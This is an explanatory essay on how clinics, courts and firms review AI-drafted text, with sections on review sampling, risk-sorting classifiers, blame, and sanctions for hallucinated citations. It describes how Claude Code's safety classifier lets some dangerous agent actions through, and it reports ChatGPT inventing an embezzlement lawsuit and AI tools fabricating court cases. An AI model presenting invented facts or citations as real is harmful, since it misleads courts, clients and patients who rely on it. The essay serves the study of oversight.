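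Sampling does little to protect individual patients. Of the 15 wrong drafts on an average day, 13 or 14 go out unreviewed. If one draft in 10,000 contains a fatal mistake, the clinic produces one about every 33 working days, but its sample includes one only about every 333. Sampling suits errors that are frequent and easy to correct, such as a wrong code on an internal form, where the clinic can go back and fix the whole batch.

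Samples can also be used to test the reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes such a scheme for companies that use AI to build AI. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, somewhat like an oral examination. If they couldn't explain it well enough, they would have to stop development and any release that depended on it until they had fixed this. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release.

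The proposal relies on the threat of an audit to influence work that the auditors never see. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A clinic could apply this with little effort by asking a clinician, once or twice a month, to explain from the chart why a reply she had approved was right. Nobody has tested whether such audits work for AI output. The audits would also need a time limit, since a clinician who sends 30 replies a day may have forgotten a good decision by the following week.

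The third option is to sort drafts by risk and spend the time on the dangerous ones, as Claude Code's auto mode does with actions. Claude Code may read and search files without any check, and it may edit files inside the project because the programmer can restore them. Only the remaining actions, such as deleting something elsewhere or sending data out, go to the classifier. Its quick first stage is designed to over-flag, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions and reduces false alarms to 0.4%, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Programmers also do their own sorting. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests.

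Whether sorting beats reviewing everything depends on the labels. Let *h* be the share of serious errors that sit in drafts labelled low-risk, which go out unread. Let *d*₁ be the detection rate when clinicians review everything in a hurry, and *d*₂ the rate when they take their time over the high-risk drafts. Sorting catches more serious errors only if

(1 − *h*) × *d*₂ > *d*₁

If reviewers catch a third of serious errors when hurried and would catch half with more time, sorting outputs by label helps only when the labels are wrong on less than a third of serious errors. Above that rate, the clinic would catch more by reviewing everything in a hurry. If more time didn't help reviewers at all, any wrong label on a serious error would make sorting the worse choice.

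Software is likely to mislabel a message's risk when it judges by the type of message. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined AI replies to primary care patients and found problems with how they delivered information in 53% of replies to clerical messages and 40% of replies to general ones. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 62 clerical messages, and the clerical replies had fewer problems of some other kinds. Still, the figures don't support the assumption that routine requests get sound answers. Even a routine refill request can be dangerous if the chart shows a new prescription that interacts badly with the old one.

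The worst case is a risk label based on the same mistake as the draft. If a model mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, it will write a reassuring reply and, if asked, rate the message as low-risk, so the mistake also keeps the reply from being reviewed. A separate model would help to the extent that it made different mistakes. Fixed rules that don't depend on the model's rating would also help, such as sending every message about a vomiting child to a clinician. The missed cases in Anthropic's test of its classifier were a little different, because in most of those the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

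A clinic that sorts by risk can estimate *h* only by checking drafts it has labelled low-risk. Suppose it labels 240 drafts a day low-risk and checks 24 of them. If it finds no serious errors in the 480 drafts it checks over 20 working days, the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number checked) puts the true rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, provided the reviewers would have caught every error. If they catch only a third, the limit rises to 1.9%, which would allow four or five seriously wrong messages a day. The person who checks this sample therefore needs the full chart and far more than 80 seconds per draft.

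## Who is responsible when a reviewed output is wrong

However the clinic divides its review time, some wrong replies will reach patients. Suppose a clinician approves a draft that tells a patient to keep taking a blood thinner that a cardiologist has stopped, and the patient is hospitalized with a bleed. The approval record contains the clinician's name, so the patient, the hospital and the software company all have an obvious person to blame.

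### The argument for holding the reviewer responsible

The reasoning behind that blame goes roughly like this:

1. Someone must answer for content that an organisation releases.
2. The reviewer could have found the error.
3. The reviewer had the time, the information and the authority to stop it.
4. So the reviewer answers for it.

Someone must answer for a wrong output, since software can't apologise, pay compensation or lose a licence. Philosophers call it a "responsibility gap" when nobody can fairly be held responsible for what an automated system did. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes meaningful human control as a response to such gaps. The concept concerns how much influence over an action, and how much awareness of it, a person should have.

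Several people can be responsible for the same error in different ways. The clinician may owe the patient an apology and a correction, and her licensing board may discipline her. In many countries, her employer pays the damages if her carelessness at work injured the patient.

Whether the reviewer could have found and stopped the error depends on her circumstances. The clinician with 300 drafts and 400 minutes can give any one draft the two minutes it needs, but not all of them. Once a patient is in hospital, she could always have caught that error, because everyone now knows which draft to look at. What her colleagues would have done also matters. Three quarters of the physicians in the simulation missed the child's diabetic emergency. It is difficult to call a clinician careless for missing what most of her peers miss, although a court can decide that a whole profession's habits are careless.

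She also has the authority to reject any draft, but not to stop accepting messages. If she reviews every draft properly, a hundred patients will wait until tomorrow, and some of them may come to harm too.

A junior employee may not even have the authority to reject an AI draft. Suppose a clinic tells a receptionist to confirm and send the drafts, and her manager complains whenever she returns one. It is fair to hold her responsible for a wrong appointment date that she saw and ignored. But the person who gave her the task should be responsible for a wrong dose, because she doesn't know the right one and isn't allowed to change it.

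The argument works best for a lawyer who files a brief citing an invented court decision. She can check whether a case exists in a legal database within a minute, so checking 60 citations takes about an hour. Reading the cases takes much longer, but she has to do that with or without AI. She can delete any citation she can't confirm, and she decides how many the brief contains, whereas the clinician doesn't decide how many patients write to her.

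### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people blame an operator who had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, and few focused on the engineers who had designed the control room or the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. A clinician is in a similar position if her screen shows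 the chart page that lists the blood thinner but not the page where the cardiologist stopped it.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software fault made the display indicate that the machine hadn't delivered the dose, so technicians delivered it again. By the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones form most easily just after a publicised accident. Her comparison of the cases also suggests that they form around operators who had some information and control, but not enough. Many people who click "approve" on AI outputs are in that position. In 2015, Tesla proposed that drivers approve each automatic lane change by operating the turn signal, which would have created a record of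 their consent.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines can't answer to society in the same way. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, one of her cases, had only four minutes and twenty seconds between the failure of their speed sensors and the crash. A lawyer with weeks to prepare a brief can't claim the same time pressure.

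Green (2021) argues more broadly against relying on reviewers in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policy documents and concluded that human reviewers mostly can't do what the policies expect. Officials may follow wrong recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the result worse. The policies nonetheless reassure the public, so agencies adopt flawed tools and leave frontline staff to take the blame.

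Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system made a false match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use such a system. He also points out that agencies can praise an algorithm's precision when they introduce it, then call it a mere "second opinion" when critics object. A company does much the same when it sells a drafting tool as a way to save time, then tells clinicians to check every word.

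Green's evidence comes mainly from predictive algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody can look up the correct answer when a judge reviews the score. Green's pessimism therefore applies well to judgements in a draft, such as whether a vomiting child needs to come in today. It applies less to plain factual errors, such as a wrong potassium value, because a clinician can look up the correct one.

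### What a reviewer is there to do

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. They call one version of this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker who sees that an algorithm lacks some ability adds a person who has it and expects to get the strengths of both. But the combination can create problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias.

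They distinguish several roles for the human reviewer, who may be there to correct errors, give the affected person someone to hold accountable, slow the process down, or keep a human in a job. The Social Science Research Council (2026) reports that unions and labour advocates in the United States want laws requiring a human in the loop partly to protect against job losses, but warns that such laws could end up co-opting workers.

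A reviewer who corrects errors needs time and access to the patient's chart, while one who only provides accountability just has to be named. The receptionist only provides accountability, and if the clinic tells patients that she corrects errors, it has created a moral crumple zone. This is why Crootof and colleagues want regulators to consider the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of just requiring that a human be present.

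*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) emphasises that reviewers can also have bad incentives. A clinic that pays clinicians per answered message gives them a reason to approve drafts without checking them. Laux borrows a solution from democratic constitutions, which limit what a bad official can do instead of assuming that officials are good. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having several people decide together. A clinic might have two clinicians approve every change of dose and have a different person check low-risk drafts each month.

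### Professional duty and proof that review works

Defenders of individual responsibility can reply that professionals have accepted it. Patients and clients usually can't check the work themselves, so they rely on someone whose licence depends on doing it properly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely known case about invented citations, the judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool but wrote that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over their filings. If lawyers could blame the software, they would no longer have to check its output. Being accountable also seems to change how people behave, as Mosier and colleagues' experiment suggests. Individual responsibility also gives a clinician a good reason to refuse when her manager wants forty replies approved in ten minutes.

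Green would answer that automation bias persists even after people have had training and explicit instructions to verify. A clinician with a duty to verify may try harder, but she may still lack the time, or a page she needs may be missing from her screen.

He therefore wants the organisation to prove that review works before it relies on it. A government agency would have to justify the tool in a written report, with experiments showing that people can oversee it. Researchers would first test laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then the professionals who would use the tool. The public would review the report before the agency could use the tool, and the agency would keep monitoring its staff afterwards. A clinic could similarly have its clinicians review drafts with planted errors at their normal pace, then publish the detection rate. If they caught only a third of the errors,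 the clinic could hardly tell an injured patient that it had relied on careful review.

Such a test would be expensive for a small practice, and a vendor may replace the model before the test is finished. A hospital group or the vendor could run one test for many clinics, though the result would depend on each clinic's workload. Green also worries that effective review could help legitimise systems that governments shouldn't use at all, such as facial recognition by the police. This concern applies less to drafted replies to patients.

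There is also an economic reason to hold the clinic liable. Suppose 15 of its 300 daily drafts are wrong and its hurried clinicians catch five. If doubling their review time would let them catch half of the wrong drafts, two or three fewer patients a day would receive a wrong reply. Only the clinic can pay for the extra time. If patients could claim only against the clinician, the clinic would save the wages and pay for none of the harm.

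*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the European Union's AI Act gets this division of responsibility only partly right, because its focus on providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In a clinic, the context includes the length of the queue, which the provider doesn't control.

Professional duty and organisational proof are compatible, because holding one party responsible does not make the other less responsible. A clinician should answer for sending a draft unread, and a clinic that allows 80 seconds per draft should answer for the errors a careful person would miss in that time.

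### Invented cases in court filings

The best-documented failures of review involve court filings, because judges publish their findings. In US federal courts, Rule 11 requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they sign a filing. Courts take this to mean that lawyers must read the cases they cite.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers, Peter LoDuca and Steven Schwartz, submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz did the research and LoDuca signed. LoDuca reviewed the text, but he testified that he read it for flow and grammar, and he looked up none of the cases. When others questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two men and their firm to pay $5,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. He also ordered them to write to each judge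 named as an author in the six fake opinions.

An Illinois case from December 2025 shows how review can fail even when several people are supposed to do it. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to draft a filing and relied on other partners to review it. They reviewed it, but the lead lawyer didn't consider checking cases part of his final review. The firm's policy required whoever used AI to check its output "meticulously", and several of its lawyers, including the drafter, had published articles about the danger of not checking. The lead lawyer argued that only one of 58 citations was false, but opposing counsel found 14 instances in which the cited cases didn't support the claims. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the drafter $10,000. Dividing the fines this way makes sense, because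 the drafter skipped her check and the firm had let everyone assume that someone else was doing it.

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

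Lack of time has not excused lawyers. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, a lawyer with serious health problems believed he couldn't get another extension. He left some of the research to his staff and didn't check their citations. The brief contained at least 15 fabricated cases and nine invented quotations, and the court fined him $10,000. The judges considered the supposed lack of extensions irrelevant to his choice to file, according to the decision quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026). His firm had banned AI for legal research. He blamed an "unverified search engine" the staff had used, so the ban probably gave him false confidence.

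A lawyer also can't let other people file under his name. In the LiveVideo litigation in New York, a lawyer let others use his login for the court's filing system to submit papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained the AI tool's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". According to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026), the court ordered the lawyer and his client to pay a penalty jointly and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. These first sanctions were based on the lawyer's abandonment of his duty, not on the use of AI itself, which served as evidence of it.

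*Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark dispute, is the leading case of 2026 because of what the client lost. Affable Avenue's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief that Judge Katherine Polk Failla called "peppered with false citations". Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited didn't exist. When the judge asked for an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and so did a later brief. Feldman said he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The judge found that he had acted in bad faith, and added that citing cases without reading them would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true.

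On February 5, 2026, she entered a default judgment against Affable Avenue, so the company lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem. The client, which had no part in the review, bore the most serious consequence. Its remedy is presumably a malpractice suit against Feldman, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests, but it would have to pay for that suit and might not recover what it lost.

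Courts care more about a lawyer's failure to check citations than about whether AI produced them. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court punished two Tennessee lawyers for more than 24 fake citations without establishing whether they had used AI, according to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations*. Mondaq's *6th Circuit Court Of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions For Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals* reports that the court also observed that AI is more likely to invent a case when no real one supports the point. A lawyer who looks up a citation and finds that it is fake may therefore also learn that the argument is weak.

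Penalties also depend on how lawyers behave afterwards. In *Dec v. Mullin*, another appeals court only admonished a lawyer who had copied citations to two nonexistent cases from someone else's brief. He apologised, and he had cited the cases for a legal standard that nobody disputed. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the judges also criticised opposing counsel, less severely, for not noticing.

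### Two judges and a consultancy

Judges have also issued rulings containing unchecked AI text. In July 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a case against the drug company CorMedix after a defence lawyer pointed out false quotations and misdescribed cases. The same month, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order about the state's ban on diversity programmes because it named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law.

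Both judges explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who published them that October. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, against the judge's rules, and a clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, a similar tool. Both offices normally checked drafts before issuing them, but these drafts went out before that review was complete. A control that blocked release until the citations were checked could have stopped both. The errors mainly harmed the parties, whose lawyers had to find them and ask for corrections, and public confidence in the courts. Neither judge was fined, which is awkward because lawyers pay thousands of dollars for a similar lapse. However, the judges did withdraw their orders, while the lawyers in *Mata* at first defended their fake cases.

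Deloitte's Australian firm had to return part of its fee for similar errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid it about A$440,000 to review a system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to works that didn't exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment and issued a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

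A client could reasonably expect a consultancy to check its references, and the department could have checked a sample before accepting the report. Deloitte told the Associated Press only that it had resolved the matter with its client, so it isn't publicly clear whether somebody skipped the check or did it badly. An outsider with no obligation to review the report found the errors. The government still paid most of the fee.

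### Failures that become public

These cases can't show how often review succeeds, because no court hears about an invented case that a clerk deletes before filing. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of court documents that contain AI fabrications. By June 2026 it had 1,600 examples from 35 countries, 1,116 of them from the United States, according to The Straits Times. Those 1,600 could be what remained after reviewers caught half of 3,200 faulty drafts, or 99% of 160,000. The database also lacks the errors that nobody has noticed.

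The cases show which steps can fail, but the evidence is selective. Most of the sanctioned lawyers skipped the check instead of doing it carefully and missing something. Judges punish carelessness more readily than honest mistakes, so careful reviews that failed are probably less visible. Court documents also have readers with a strong interest in finding errors. A defence lawyer studied Neals's opinion because her client's case depended on it, and clients pay opposing counsel to look for weaknesses in a brief. Nobody examines a clinic's reply to a patient this way, so a similar list of clinical cases would probably miss far more failures.

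### What a warning did for OpenAI

The lawyers and Deloitte were held responsible for text they had released. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host, Mark Walters, tried to hold the model's developer responsible instead. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun rights organisation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, the summary was accurate. When he gave it only a link, ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the document, but after several more attempts it invented a lawsuit that accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl already had the complaint and a press release about the case, and within an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts.

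Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. She gave three independent reasons:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as a statement of fact.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and Riehl's own experience of the tool both supported the first reason. The warnings also counted as evidence that the company had taken care. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it had released a model it knew would invent facts. The judge rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every false output, however careful the developer had been.

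The warning helped OpenAI considerably, but Walters would have lost even without it because he had no damages. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to learn much from, but that lawsuits of this kind have no future if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will continue to carry as much weight as people trust AI more. A harder case would involve someone who believed the output and published it.

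A clinic that puts a label under an unreviewed reply shouldn't expect the same protection. Riehl recognised the false summary because he had the complaint and knew the organisation, but a patient may have nothing to check the advice against.
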